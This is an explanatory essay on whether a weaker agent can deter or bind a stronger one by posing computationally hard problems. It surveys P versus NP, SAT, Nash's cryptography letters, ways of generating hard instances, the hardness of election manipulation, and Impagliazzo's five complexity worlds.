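# Posing hard problems to a stronger opponent: deterrence and cooperation if P ≠ NP

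## The argument and the ideas it needs

Some computational problems seem much harder to solve than to state or check. A computer can multiply two large primes in a moment, but recovering them from their product can take years, while checking a proposed answer takes only one multiplication. Cryptographers have relied on gaps of this kind since the 1970s to keep messages secret. An agent with little computing power could also give a hard problem to an agent with far more, making the stronger agent use computing time that it cannot fake. This demand on its computing time might deter the stronger agent from some act or help hold it to an agreement.

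Call the weaker agent the poser and the stronger one the solver. Suppose the poser owns a laptop and the solver owns a building full of machines, and the solver wants something that the poser controls, such as access to a service. The poser sends an *instance*, meaning one concrete case of a problem (a particular 600-digit number to factor, say), and grants access only in return for a correct answer. The solver can do the work, refuse, or send back something that merely looks like an answer. The poser gains leverage from this only if five premises hold:

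1. The poser can produce hard instances cheaply.
2. The solver cannot answer them below a known cost.
3. The poser can check answers cheaply.
4. The solver loses something by refusing or by faking an answer.
5. The cost is large enough to change what the solver does.

If hard instances take as much work to make as to solve, a poser with a laptop will run out of computing power long before a solver with a building full of machines. If the solver knows a shortcut, it can answer with almost no work. A poser that cannot check answers has to accept random digits, and a solver with nothing at stake can ignore the problem. Even if none of these difficulties arises, a solver whose machines stand idle at night may do the work and carry on as before.

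The theory of computing can settle only part of this. Suppose the act is worth *g* to the solver, and the money and time it would spend on an answer are worth *c*. The solver gains *g* − *c* by answering and nothing by declining, so it gives up the act when *c* is greater than *g*. A theorem about computing can at best set a minimum number of steps for finding an answer. It doesn't determine *g*, or how much money or time the solver spends on each step.

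The argument has no single author. It draws on complexity theory, cryptography and game theory. The complexity theory has to come first because P ≠ NP, the conjecture people usually have in mind here, covers less of the list than it seems to.

### Solving and checking

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Scott Aaronson, 2011) describes complexity theory's central question as whether the resources needed to solve a problem grow reasonably with its size *n*, like *n* or *n*², or unreasonably, like 2ⁿ. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if some fixed power of *n* bounds its number of steps. When *n* = 100, a machine that does a billion steps a second finishes an algorithm with *n*² steps in ten microseconds, but needs about 40 trillion years for one with 2ⁿ steps.

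Growth rates matter even more when the two sides are unequal. Suppose the solver has a million times the poser's computing power. On a problem that takes *n*² steps, it can handle instances a thousand times as large in the same time. On a problem that takes 2ⁿ steps, it can raise *n* by only about 20, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. The poser could cancel the advantage by making its instances slightly longer. This is most of the idea's appeal, but it requires that the solver can do no better than 2ⁿ steps, which is a much stronger condition than the absence of a polynomial-time algorithm.

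Real problems are less clear-cut. Schoolbook multiplication of two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² steps. For factoring an *n*-digit number, Aaronson gives roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of *n* steps for the fastest method then known, and calls the gap between the two tasks conjectured. Aaronson also concedes that "polynomial" doesn't always mean "fast", since an exponential algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would beat a polynomial one taking *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps at any practical size. The defence is that, in practice, polynomial algorithms have so often been usable, and exponential ones unusable, that theorists became comfortable equating "polynomial" with "fast".

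*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. *NP* (short for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial") is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a *witness*, a short piece of evidence that anyone can check in polynomial time. Factoring is in NP when it is written as a yes-or-no question: does this number have a divisor greater than 1 and no greater than *k*? The witness is the divisor. The yes-or-no form loses little, because someone who could answer such questions could find a factor by halving the range each time, using at most about 330 questions for a 100-digit number.

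Mathematical proofs, too, can be hard to find but are routine to check. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson discusses, the logician Kurt Gödel considered how to decide whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. A machine could try every string up to that length, but for *n* = 1000 that means some 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. Gödel wondered whether a much faster method might exist.

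Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker with a fast algorithm can ignore the witness and compute the answer directly. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. If P ≠ NP, some problems whose answers can be checked quickly have no polynomial-time algorithm.

### Satisfiability, and why it stands for the rest

The standard example of an NP problem is *satisfiability*, or SAT. An instance is a logical formula over variables that can each be true or false, and the question is whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. Here is a small one with three variables and four clauses:

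(*x* or *y*) and (not *x* or *z*) and (not *y* or not *z*) and (*x* or not *y* or *z*)

Every clause has to come out true. With three variables there are 2³ = 8 assignments, few enough to try by hand:

| *x* | *y* | *z* | First clause that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | *x* or *y* |
| false | false | true | *x* or *y* |
| false | true | false | *x* or not *y* or *z* |
| false | true | true | not *y* or not *z* |
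| true | false | false | not *x* or *z* |
| true | false | true | none |
| true | true | false | not *x* or *z* |
| true | true | true | not *y* or not *z* |

The formula has exactly one solution, with *x* true, *y* false and *z* true. That assignment is the witness, and a reader can confirm it without the table by checking each of the four clauses once. A formula with 100 variables would need a table of 2¹⁰⁰ rows, but checking an assignment would still take only a single pass through the clauses.

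Adding a fifth clause, (not *x* or *y*), rules out the one surviving row. The answer becomes "no", and the evidence for it is the entire table. Nobody knows of a kind of short witness that exists for every unsatisfiable formula, and the definition of NP does not require one. If a poser sends an instance that has no solution, an honest solver may find nothing after enormous effort and look just like a solver that never tried.

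SAT matters far beyond logic because other problems, such as factoring, can be translated into it. A circuit that multiplies two numbers consists of simple gates, and a few clauses describe each gate. If a gate's output *c* should be true exactly when its inputs *a* and *b* are both true, three clauses are enough: (not *c* or *a*), (not *c* or *b*), (*c* or not *a* or not *b*). The full formula combines the clauses for every gate with clauses that fix the output to the number being factored and exclude 1 as a factor. Any satisfying assignment then gives two factors. The formula is only polynomially longer than the number, so a fast algorithm for SAT would also give a fast algorithm for factoring.

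Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that every problem in NP translates into SAT. In 1972, Richard Karp introduced a technique for showing the same of other problems, and researchers have since added thousands more, according to his short account *P Versus NP*. They call such problems *NP-complete*. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give polynomial-time algorithms for everything in NP, so if P ≠ NP, none of them has one. Nobody has shown that factoring is NP-complete, and it could turn out to be easy even if P ≠ NP. A poser who relies on factoring is therefore making a separate assumption that factoring is hard.

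### Posing is a third task

The fast check in premise 3 is part of the definition of NP. P ≠ NP partly supports premise 2, because it implies that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem. Hard instances must then exist, but neither P ≠ NP nor the definition of NP gives the poser a way to find one.

Long formulas can be easy to solve. The formula *x*₁ and *x*₂ and so on up to *x*₁₀₀ has a truth table with 2¹⁰⁰ rows, but the solution is obviously to make every variable true. A poser who just writes down big formulas may be posing problems that are as easy as this one but look harder. The poser needs a fast random procedure that regularly produces hard instances, which requires average-case hardness. Preferably, the poser would also know the answers to those instances, which one-way functions would make possible. Theorists do not know how to derive either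 average-case hardness or one-way functions from P ≠ NP.

### An open question in December 2026

P ≠ NP is unproved. Basu and Sabin (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, that the question has confounded scientists for 55 years and that most computer scientists believe P and NP differ. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, covers recent work on two other prize problems but contains no news of this one.

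In October the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP about the time needed to solve SAT. On 23 November both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported lowering his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation and raising it to 96% after the proofs. The refutation shows that a widely used assumption about a problem's difficulty can be false without P ≠ NP being false.

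A proof that P = NP would not automatically make every posed problem easy to solve either, because the algorithm might take *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, told Basu and Sabin that in that case almost all cryptography would become breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice. In the same article, Aaronson was "virtually certain", on the word of several sources, that AI laboratories were holding back major cryptographic results. Such secrecy would be a problem for Premise 2, which requires the poser to know how much computation a problem takes. The poser can only know what the public knows, and a much stronger solver is the sort of opponent that might have found a shortcut and kept it secret.

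### Nash's letters

The game theorist John Nash described the asymmetry between making and breaking a code before complexity theory existed as a field. In early 1955 he wrote to the US National Security Agency (NSA) about a cipher machine he had designed and a general principle behind it (*John Nash on cryptography*, 1955). Nash considered a cipher with a secret key of *r* binary digits and assumed that the enemy knows everything except the key. After about *r* digits of enciphered message, the enemy has enough information to determine the key, so only the length of the computation protects the message. The designer can easily make trying all 2^*r* keys impractical, but the enemy has quicker methods against crude ciphers. A substitution cipher, which swaps each letter for another, has 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶) possible keys, but a codebreaker can work out the key one letter at a time, in what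 Nash estimated to be around *r*² or *r*³ steps.

Nash therefore proposed to classify ciphers by how fast the work of finding the key grows with *r*, and conjectured that for almost all sufficiently complex ciphers the average work grows exponentially. (The letter is handwritten, and the transcriber marks the word "mean", given here as "average", as uncertain.) Nash did not expect anyone to prove the conjecture, but if it was true, code-makers should eventually prevail over code-breakers. The LibreTexts chapter *Basing Cryptography on Limits of Computation* credits Nash with an idea ahead of its time, that a cipher can be secure even if an attack is possible, as long as the attack takes too much computation to carry out.

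In a 2012 commentary published alongside Nash's letters, the computer scientist David Johnson explains how the conjecture bears on P versus NP. The question of whether some key that fits the known messages begins with a given string of digits is in NP, because the key itself is the witness. Answering *r* such questions recovers the whole key one digit at a time. If P equalled NP, all of them would be easy and Nash's conjecture would be false. The conjecture is also stronger than P ≠ NP, because it excludes running times such as *n* to the power log *n*, which are neither polynomial nor exponential. At *n* = 100, with logarithms to base 2, a machine that would need 40 trillion years for 2¹⁰⁰ steps would finish that many steps in about five hours. If "mean" is the right reading, Nash was writing about hardness for typical keys, which is closer to what a poser needs than hardness on some instances.

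Readers disagree about how much else Nash foresaw. Aaronson, in *My 116-page survey article on P vs. NP*, says the letters come close to raising the P versus NP question. Markus Kroetzsch, another commentator whose remarks are printed with the letters, sees real foresight about cryptography but no sign that Nash thought of hardness as something mathematicians could define precisely and prove.

Nash's machine did badly, although by his formula a version with only ten storage places would have about 5.5 × 10¹⁹ keys. The NSA replied in March 1955 that the principles, "although ingenious", did not meet its requirements, and it noted internally that the system "affords only limited security". According to Johnson, modern researchers have found it easy to break. Nash's general conjecture was plausible, but his particular design did not live up to it. A poser with a favourite family of hard problems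 could easily end up in the same position.

### Deterrence and cooperation

Nash's codebreaker can give up at any time and lose only the message. Premises 4 and 5 are about what the solver stands to lose, and how they work depends on what the poser wants.

In *deterrence*, the poser wants the solver to give up an act. Ideally, the solver finds that *c* is greater than *g* and gives up the act without doing any computing. Refusal is therefore a success, so premise 4 requires only that a solver who refuses or fakes cannot go ahead with the act anyway.

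In *cooperation*, the two sides keep an agreement that leaves both better off than if both broke it, even though each would gain by breaking it alone. For example, each side might get 3 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both break it, while a side that breaks it alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose the poser makes the solver do computing that lowers the solver's payoff by 3. If the solver has to do this work whatever it decides, it gets 0 by keeping the agreement and 2 by breaking it alone, so breaking it is still better by 2. The work changes which choice is better only if the solver can avoid it by keeping the agreement. The solver then gets 3 by keeping the agreement and 2 by breaking it alone.

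That still binds only the solver. The poser is as tempted as before to break the agreement, and once the solver can no longer profit from breaking it, the poser can break it alone and collect 5. A solver that expects this has no reason to sign. Deterrence only requires changing the solver's incentives, but an agreement also requires the solver to have some reason to trust the poser.

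## What P ≠ NP alone gives the weaker agent

A poser can't deter or bind anyone until it has a hard instance to send. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time program for SAT gives wrong answers on infinitely many formulas. (If it failed on only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of the right answers, and the program would then solve SAT in polynomial time.) The poser still has to find one of these formulas. Testing the program on every string of 100 binary digits would take 2¹⁰⁰ runs, and the poser would also need the right answers to compare against.

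*If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case* (Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma, 2007) gives a much shorter method, which runs the program on a formula about its own mistakes. The method takes the text of any polynomial-time program for SAT and produces at most three formulas. For infinitely many formula lengths, the program answers at least one of them incorrectly.

### A formula about the program's own mistakes

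Suppose the program answers only "yes" or "no". The poser wants to turn the statement "this program answers some formula of length *n* wrongly" into a formula and give it to the program. If the statement is true, a "no" is itself a mistake, and the poser can try to use a "yes" to find the mistake. But the translation into SAT works only for statements with short witnesses. A wrong "no" has one, the satisfying assignment that the program missed, but a wrong "yes" may have none, because the formula is unsatisfiable.

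So the poser makes the program back up each "yes" by fixing the variables one at a time and asking again after each choice. Suppose the program answers "yes" to the earlier formula with three variables and four clauses, whose only solution has *x* true, *y* false and *z* true. The poser asks again with *x* set to true, then with *x* set to false. If the program answers "no" both times, its answers contradict each other, since a satisfiable formula must stay satisfiable under at least one of the two values. The poser can stop there without knowing which of the three answers is wrong (here it is the "no" for *x* true). If the program answers "yes" for one of the values, the poser keeps that value and moves on to *y*. Once every variable has a value, the poser checks the assignment. If it fails, the program's last "yes" was wrong, because the formula had no variables left and was false.

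This search never reports a solution that doesn't exist, so the poser can now use a better statement, that the search finds no assignment for some satisfiable formula of length *n*. A witness is such a formula together with an assignment that satisfies it, and anyone can check it by running the search. The statement therefore translates into a SAT formula, *F*, much as a multiplication circuit does, with clauses for every step of the computation.

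The poser runs the search on *F*, at a length *n* for which the statement is true. If the program contradicts itself, the poser has its three formulas. If the program answers "no" to *F*, then *F* is a formula it gets wrong. Otherwise the search succeeds, and the assignment it finds encodes a satisfiable formula *G* of length *n* on which the search fails. The poser then runs the search on *G*. Because this search fails, the program either contradicts itself or wrongly answers "no" to *G*. P ≠ NP is needed only to guarantee that there are mistakes to find.

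### What the poser pays

*F* encodes the program's whole run on formulas of length *n*. If that run takes *n*^*a* steps, *F* is at least about *n*^*a* symbols long, and running the program on *F* takes about *n*^(*a*²) steps. Gutfreund and colleagues bound the whole procedure by *n*^(*d*·*a*²) steps, where *d* is a constant. For *n* = 100 and *a* = 3, the solver's program takes a million steps, or a millisecond at a billion steps a second. Even with *d* = 1, the poser needs 10¹⁸ steps, or about 32 years at that speed.

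The comparison is less lopsided if the poser sends *F*, because the solver has to process the long formula too. But by then the poser has already run the solver's program on *F* at least once, and perhaps twice more for every variable, so it has done at least as much work as the solver will. Premise 1 therefore fails when the poser is a laptop and the solver is a building full of machines.

The poser could try to avoid the runs by sending *F* straight to the solver. If the solver returns an assignment, the poser learns a formula that the solver's program fails on, along with that formula's solution. If the solver answers "no", the poser can't tell whether the solver is wrong or *F* has no solution. The poser also still has to write *F* out, which takes about as long as running the program on a formula of length *n*.

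The method also needs the text of the solver's program to encode, so the poser can't use it against a solver that keeps its software private. Gutfreund and colleagues report a partial workaround by Albert Atserias, who showed how to find hard instances for a small circuit by querying it, without seeing its design. His version starts from a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Both methods work only against fast solvers. A program that tries every assignment is slow, but it makes no mistakes for the poser to find.

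P ≠ NP guarantees that any fast program makes mistakes at infinitely many lengths, but not at every length. A fast program could still be right at every length from a thousand to a trillion. At a length where the program makes no mistakes, the statement behind *F* is false, and the poser's procedure may still print formulas, but the solver will answer all of them correctly. A poser who needs a formula of 10,000 symbols therefore has no guarantee that the program makes mistakes at that length.

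Even at a bad length, the poser doesn't know which of its formulas is the hard one, so if it sends one at random, the solver may well get it right. Vereshchagin's *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper* raised the guaranteed error rate for solvers that use random choices from just under 1/6 to just under 1/3.

Gutfreund and colleagues also describe a poser that doesn't need to know the solver's program. It picks a program at random from the start of a list of all programs, runs it for slightly longer than polynomial time, and sends the output to the solver. For any solver, some program on the list generates formulas that the solver gets wrong, and the poser occasionally picks that program. As the formulas get longer, the poser draws from more of the list and picks the right program less often. It also runs for longer than any polynomial-time solver, so working without the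 solver's program takes even more computing.

Average-case hardness would require a single fast procedure that produces instances on which even solvers that run longer than the procedure fail. Gutfreund and colleagues doubt that their technique can achieve this, because the poser must be able to run the solver.

### Instances with answers

A poser that doesn't know whether its formula has a solution can't hold a "no" against the solver. The computer scientist Adam Smith therefore suggested looking for a "dream-breaker", a procedure that outputs a formula the program fails on together with a satisfying assignment. Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan (2009), in *Hard instances for satisfiability and quasi-one-way functions*, built one that assumes only P ≠ NP for deterministic solvers. (For solvers that use random choices it needs a slightly stronger assumption.)

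They consider solvers that look for an assignment and check it before answering, so their only possible mistake is to miss a solution. Their formula Φₙ encodes the statement that the solver misses a solution to some formula whose length is between the *k*-th root of *n* and *n*, for a suitable constant *k*. If the solver keeps solving these formulas as *n* grows, each solution contains a formula the solver fails to solve and an assignment that satisfies it, which is what the poser wants.

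Suppose instead that beyond some point the solver never solves any Φₙ. The poser takes a small true one past that point, Φₘ, and solves it by brute force. Since Φₘ is a satisfiable formula that the solver fails to solve, Φₘ and its solution together are a witness for a longer Φₙ. The solver fails to solve the longer formula too, so that formula and its witness are in turn a witness for a still longer one. The poser can repeat this indefinitely, always having a complete solution to the formula it poses.

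*n* has to be far larger than *m*. Brute force takes about 2^(*m*^*k*) steps, which is polynomial in *n* only because *n* is larger than that. If *m* is 100 and *k* is 2, the guarantee applies only to formulas of more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ symbols.

Bogdanov and colleagues then remove the need to know the solver's program. For any polynomial time limit *t*(*n*), they construct a sampler that outputs a formula and a solution. For infinitely many *n*, every solver within the limit usually fails on the formula. For each *i* from 1 to *n*, the sampler combines the first *i* programs on a standard list into one solver that runs each for *t*(*n*) steps, and applies the dream-breaker to that solver. It keeps the last formula that the corresponding solver fails to solve.

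This sampler runs in time polynomial in *t*(*n*) but longer than *t*(*n*), since running the full bundle once on a single formula already takes *n* times the solver's limit. Suppose the solver's machines are a million times as fast as the poser's laptop. A month of work on the laptop then equals about 2.6 seconds of the solver's. With *n* = 1,000, a month on the laptop would produce an instance that defeats, at best, a solver that gives up after 2.6 milliseconds.

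"Every solver" also needs a qualification, because at length *n* the bundle contains only the first *n* programs. There are 2¹⁰⁰ programs of just 100 bits, and a working SAT solver is far longer than that, so it would enter the bundle only at lengths too great for anyone to write out.

Bogdanov and colleagues use the sampler to build a *quasi-one-way function*. A one-way function is fast to compute and hard to invert. A quasi-one-way function is also hard to invert, but computing it may take more time than the opponent has, as long as the opponent has time to check a proposed input against the output. Their function takes a random string *x*, runs the sampler to get a formula and its solution *w*, and outputs the formula together with the digit-by-digit sum of *x* and *w*. Anyone who recovers *x* can subtract it from the sum to get *w*, so inverting the function means solving the formula.

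Bogdanov and colleagues explain the point of the checking requirement with a story from the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo, in which Professor Grouse wants to humiliate Gauss with problems that Gauss cannot solve. If Grouse is willing to spend longer inventing a problem than Gauss will spend solving it, a quasi-one-way function is enough, because Gauss can confirm the answer when Grouse reveals it. The poser with the laptop does not have that extra time. Bogdanov and colleagues say they know of no cryptographic use for these functions.

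### Hard elections

Researchers have tried using worst-case hardness as a deterrent in voting, without any method for finding hard instances. A theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s implies that every voting rule with at least three possible winners is either a dictatorship or open to *manipulation*, meaning that some voter can sometimes do better by casting a false ballot. Conitzer and Walsh give an example in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*. Three voters choose among *a*, *b* and *c*. The candidate with the most first-place votes wins, and ties go to the earliest letter. One voter ranks *a* first, another ranks *b* first, and the third likes *c* best and *a* least. If the third voter honestly votes for *c*, there is a three-way tie and *a* wins, but a false vote for *b* elects *b*.

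Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed to protect elections by making useful false ballots hard to find. The dishonest voter is then the solver, and whoever chooses the voting rule is the poser. But this poser doesn't choose the instance, which is made up of the other voters' ballots, and nobody arranges those ballots to make the problem hard. Bartholdi and colleagues conservatively assumed that the dishonest voter knows all of them.

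Their first finding was discouraging, because it showed that many common voting rules are easy to manipulate. A manipulator who wants *c* to win can put *c* at the top of the ballot, then fill each lower place with any remaining candidate who can go there without overtaking *c*. If no remaining candidate fits the next place, no ballot can make *c* win. This method takes polynomial time and works on both the usual rule, where the candidate with the most first places wins, and the Borda count, which awards points by position.

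The greedy method fails for a rule that chess federations use to separate tied players. Each candidate scores the number of head-to-head contests won minus the number lost, and a tie goes to the candidate whose defeated opponents have the highest total score. Moving one candidate up the ballot can therefore help the rivals who beat that candidate in a tie-break. Bartholdi and colleagues encoded SAT formulas as elections to prove that manipulating this rule is NP-complete.

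In their construction, each variable has two candidates, one for "true" and one for "false", who are tied until the manipulator's ballot decides between them. Each clause also has a candidate, who is tied with the manipulator's favourite on the main score and three points behind on the tie-break. The clause's candidate has beaten the three variable candidates that match the clause's terms, and gains a tie-break point for each of them who wins the contest within their pair. The clause's candidate therefore catches up with the favourite only if all three win. A loss represents a true term, so the favourite wins outright exactly when every clause contains a true term. With 100 variables, the manipulator has 2¹⁰⁰ ways to settle the contests and may have to find the only one that satisfies the formula.

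Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged how little this proves. They would have preferred a rule that was reliably hard to abuse, as in cryptography, but thought the complexity theory of the time could not provide such a result. They conceded that the hard cases might be rare, that good heuristics might exist, and that real elections might be too small for exponential growth to matter. With five candidates, for example, there are only 120 possible rankings, so a manipulator can try them all. They argued in defence that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem has the same weakness, since it shows that some sets of ballots are open to manipulation but not how many.

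### How often is manipulation hard?

Much of the later evidence suggested that NP-hardness is a weak barrier to manipulation. Under single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, manipulation by one voter is NP-hard. But Conitzer and Walsh describe an algorithm that takes about *n* × 1.62^*m* steps for *n* voters and *m* candidates. For 20 candidates, 1.62²⁰ is about 15,500, while there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rankings. In Walsh's experiments, the algorithm often worked quickly even with hundreds of candidates. The Borda count becomes NP-hard to manipulate when two voters have to coordinate, but a simple greedy method needs at most one more manipulator than the minimum needed to succeed.

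Some elections are hard to manipulate, but they look contrived. Under the veto rule, each voter votes against one candidate, and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. If voters have different weights, as shareholders do, a coalition may need to split its vetoes almost exactly evenly between two rivals to get its candidate elected. Deciding whether a set of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is NP-complete. Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, found that manipulation was hard when the votes were highly correlated and the election was "hung". Adding a single voter who voted independently made it easy.

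A coalition can often judge its chances of manipulating an election from its size alone. Conitzer and Walsh report that, for a very large class of voting rules and under some assumptions about how votes are distributed, the turning point is around the square root of the number of voters. With 10,000 voters, a coalition much smaller than 100 can almost never manipulate the election and one much larger than 100 almost always can, so size leaves the answer unclear only for coalitions close to 100.

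Theorists also tried to prove that every reasonable voting rule is often easy to manipulate. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai, Keller and colleagues, 2011) showed that a random voter who casts a random false ballot has a non-negligible chance of getting a better result, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or to having only two possible winners. With three candidates, a voter has only six ballots to try, so this result did not undermine any computational barrier to manipulation. *The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) extended it to four or more candidates for rules that treat all candidates alike, and *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) dropped that condition.

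These theorems are weaker in practice than they sound. Mossel and Rácz prove that, when voters rank *k* candidates at random, the probability that someone can gain from a false ballot is at least

ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ *n*⁶⁷ *k*¹⁶⁶),

where ε measures how far the rule is from one that nobody can manipulate. The bound is polynomial, but for 100 voters and five candidates it is below 10⁻²⁸⁹. The earlier bound of Isaksson and colleagues does better, at no more than about 10⁻³¹ for the same election. Mossel and Rácz made no attempt to find the best constants, and their conclusion is a modest one, that computational hardness can't hide manipulation completely. The case that manipulation is usually easy in practice rests more on the algorithms and experiments than on these theorems.

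The theorems also assume that each voter's ranking is independent and that every ranking is equally likely. Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010), in *AI's War on Manipulation*, object that real votes are far from random, so they consider it unsettled whether some reasonable rule is usually hard to manipulate. They also report criticism of an earlier attempt to find one test distribution of votes that could represent many realistic ones. Structure in the votes doesn't necessarily help the defender, since Conitzer and Walsh note that manipulation often becomes easier when voters' preferences follow a single left-to-right scale.

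Other researchers tried to make the rules harder to manipulate. Adding a preliminary round of head-to-head contests can make manipulation NP-hard for rules that were easy to manipulate before, but only in the worst case, so the actual ballots may still form an easy instance. Edith Elkind and Helger Lipmaa, whose work Faliszewski and Procaccia describe, modified voting rules with one-way functions, whose existence is an assumption beyond P ≠ NP.

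## Problems that are hard on average and come with a known answer

A one-way function lets a poser make a hard instance together with its answer, which P ≠ NP alone isn't known to allow. The poser picks a random input *x*, computes *y* = *f*(*x*), and asks the solver for an input that *f* maps to *y*. The poser already has one and can check the solver's answer by computing *f* once more. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Their existence implies average-case hardness, which implies P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved either converse.

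### How hard, and how often

*Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) pairs each problem with a random procedure, standing in for the poser, that outputs instances of size *n* in polynomial time. A solver's average running time is a poor measure of whether it is fast on these instances. Suppose an algorithm takes *n*² steps on every *n*-bit instance except one, which takes 2ⁿ. Its average is about *n*² + 1. If a different type of machine squares every running time, the exceptional instance takes 2²ⁿ steps and the average rises above 2ⁿ, although the algorithm is still fast on all the other instances.

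Leonid Levin's definition, in an equivalent form that Bogdanov and Trevisan give, avoids this. An algorithm is polynomial on average if there are a polynomial *p* and a number ε > 0 such that, for every *n* and *t*,

Pr[running time ≥ *t*] ≤ *p*(*n*) / *t*^ε.

Some instances may take extremely long to solve if they are rare enough. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, interprets the bound as a limit on the poser, whose advantage over the solver is at most polynomial. With *p*(*n*) = 1,000 and ε = 1/2, at most one instance in a thousand takes a trillion steps, so the poser has to draw on average at least a thousand instances to get one.

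*On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2005) defines a problem as hard on average if there is a polynomial *p* such that every polynomial-time algorithm fails on a random instance of length *n* with probability at least 1/*p*(*n*). If *p*(*n*) = *n*², a solver might fail on only one in 10,000 instances of length 100. The exact rate matters little, because Ryan O'Donnell showed that if some NP problem is hard in this weak sense, another is so hard that polynomial-time algorithms fail with probability close to 1/2 − 1/*n*^0.33. At *n* = 1,000, that is about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

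One-way functions have to be much harder than this. A function *f* is *one-way* if a polynomial-time algorithm computes it and, for every polynomial-time randomised algorithm *A* and every polynomial *p*,

Pr[*f*(*A*(*f*(*x*))) = *f*(*x*)] < 1/*p*(*n*)

once *n* is large enough, where *x* is a random string of *n* bits. *A* doesn't have to find the original *x*, because any input with the same output will do. An algorithm that succeeded on only the easiest 1% of outputs would already show that *f* isn't one-way, so a fast solver can't hope for a lucky draw.

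### Two secret primes

Suppose the poser chooses the primes 1,009 and 2,003 and sends their product, 2,021,027. A solver that tries the primes in order finds a factor on the 169th attempt, and the poser checks it with one multiplication. The poser's task is still easy with 300-digit primes, because about one in 345 odd numbers of that size is prime and fast tests can recognise them. Trying the primes in order would now take far too long, but the poser has to assume that every other method the solver might use is slow too.

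The poser should not pick a 600-digit number at random. About 92% of such numbers have a factor below 1,000, so a solver asked for any factor could usually find one with almost no work.

Choosing the primes first also lets the poser catch a solver that falsely claims there is no solution. Suppose the poser instead takes a 600-digit number from someone else's list and asks for a factor of at most 250 digits. If the solver replies that there isn't one, the poser has no quick way to check. If the poser built the number from two 300-digit primes, it can ask for a factor of at most 300 digits and immediately reject the reply that none exists.

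Planting an answer can also reveal it. To plant one in a SAT formula, the poser might choose an assignment, generate random clauses of three terms, and keep those that the assignment satisfies. Of the eight ways to negate the three variables in a clause, the assignment rules out only the one that makes all three terms false. Each term is true in four of the remaining seven. If a variable appears in 1,000 clauses, about 571 of its appearances will therefore agree with its planted value. With this many clauses, the solver can recover most of the assignment by counting whether each variable appears more often with or without negation.

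### Five worlds

Impagliazzo describes five worlds that are consistent with what is currently known, and considers how the fictional Professor Grouse's contest with the young Gauss would go in each. Grouse must be able to show the class an answer afterwards, so he poses only problems in NP.

In *Algorithmica*, P = NP or something just as useful holds, such as fast randomised algorithms for everything in NP. Gauss can turn any method for checking answers into a method for finding them, so Grouse has nothing hard to ask. A poser also couldn't tell who had sent an answer, because one computer could learn to imitate another and no password or code would distinguish them.

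In *Heuristica*, hard instances exist, but finding them is hard too. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day, and a year to find one that Gauss can't solve in a month. A poser that has to run the solver's own program to find the solver's mistakes is in much the same position.

Solving times could still grow quickly in Heuristica. Suppose a problem takes twice as long to solve as to think up, and each solution leads to the next problem. If the first problem takes time *T* to think up and 2*T* to solve, the second has taken 3*T* to think up and might take 6*T* to solve. The total time triples with every problem, reaching about 3.5 billion *T* after 20. A poser might try to exploit this by basing each problem on the solver's previous answer, so that the solver also does the work of thinking up the problems. But this growth is only possible in Heuristica, not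 guaranteed.

*Pessiland* has problems that are hard on average but no one-way functions. If Grouse has a procedure that turns random bits into an instance and its answer, Gauss can work backwards from the instance to some random bits that produce it, run the procedure on them, and read off an answer. Grouse can still pose problems that defeat Gauss, but Grouse can't solve them either. Impagliazzo considers Pessiland the worst of the worlds because it has neither general methods for solving problems nor the usual cryptography.

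In *Minicrypt*, one-way functions exist, so Grouse can give Gauss a problem that Gauss can't solve and then show him the answer. Digital signatures are also possible, so a poser can prove that it made a demand and a solver can sign an agreement. But two strangers have no way to agree on a secret while others listen.

In *Cryptomania*, Grouse can arrange for every pupil except Gauss to know the answer. A poser could likewise spare its allies the work of solving a problem, even if the solver could read every message between them. Impagliazzo thought in 1995 that Cryptomania was closest to the real world, because the RSA cryptosystem seemed secure, but he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". There was no theoretical reason for factoring to be hard, factoring algorithms had improved greatly over twenty years, and Peter Shor had just shown that a quantum computer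 could factor numbers quickly.

### When the solver says there is no solution

Grouse has to know the answer because he wants to humiliate Gauss with it. A poser that only wants to use up the solver's time doesn't need to know the answer, as long as the solver can't get away with falsely answering "no". Pessiland is therefore less bad for such a poser than for Grouse.

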